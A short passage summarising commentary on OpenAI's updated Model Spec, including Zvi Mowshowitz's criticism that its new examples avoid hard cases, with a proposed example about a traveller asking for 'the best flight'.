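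The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers it similar to the previous version in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be a traveller who has always chosen long stopovers, asks for "the best flight" and mentions that they are going to a funeral.
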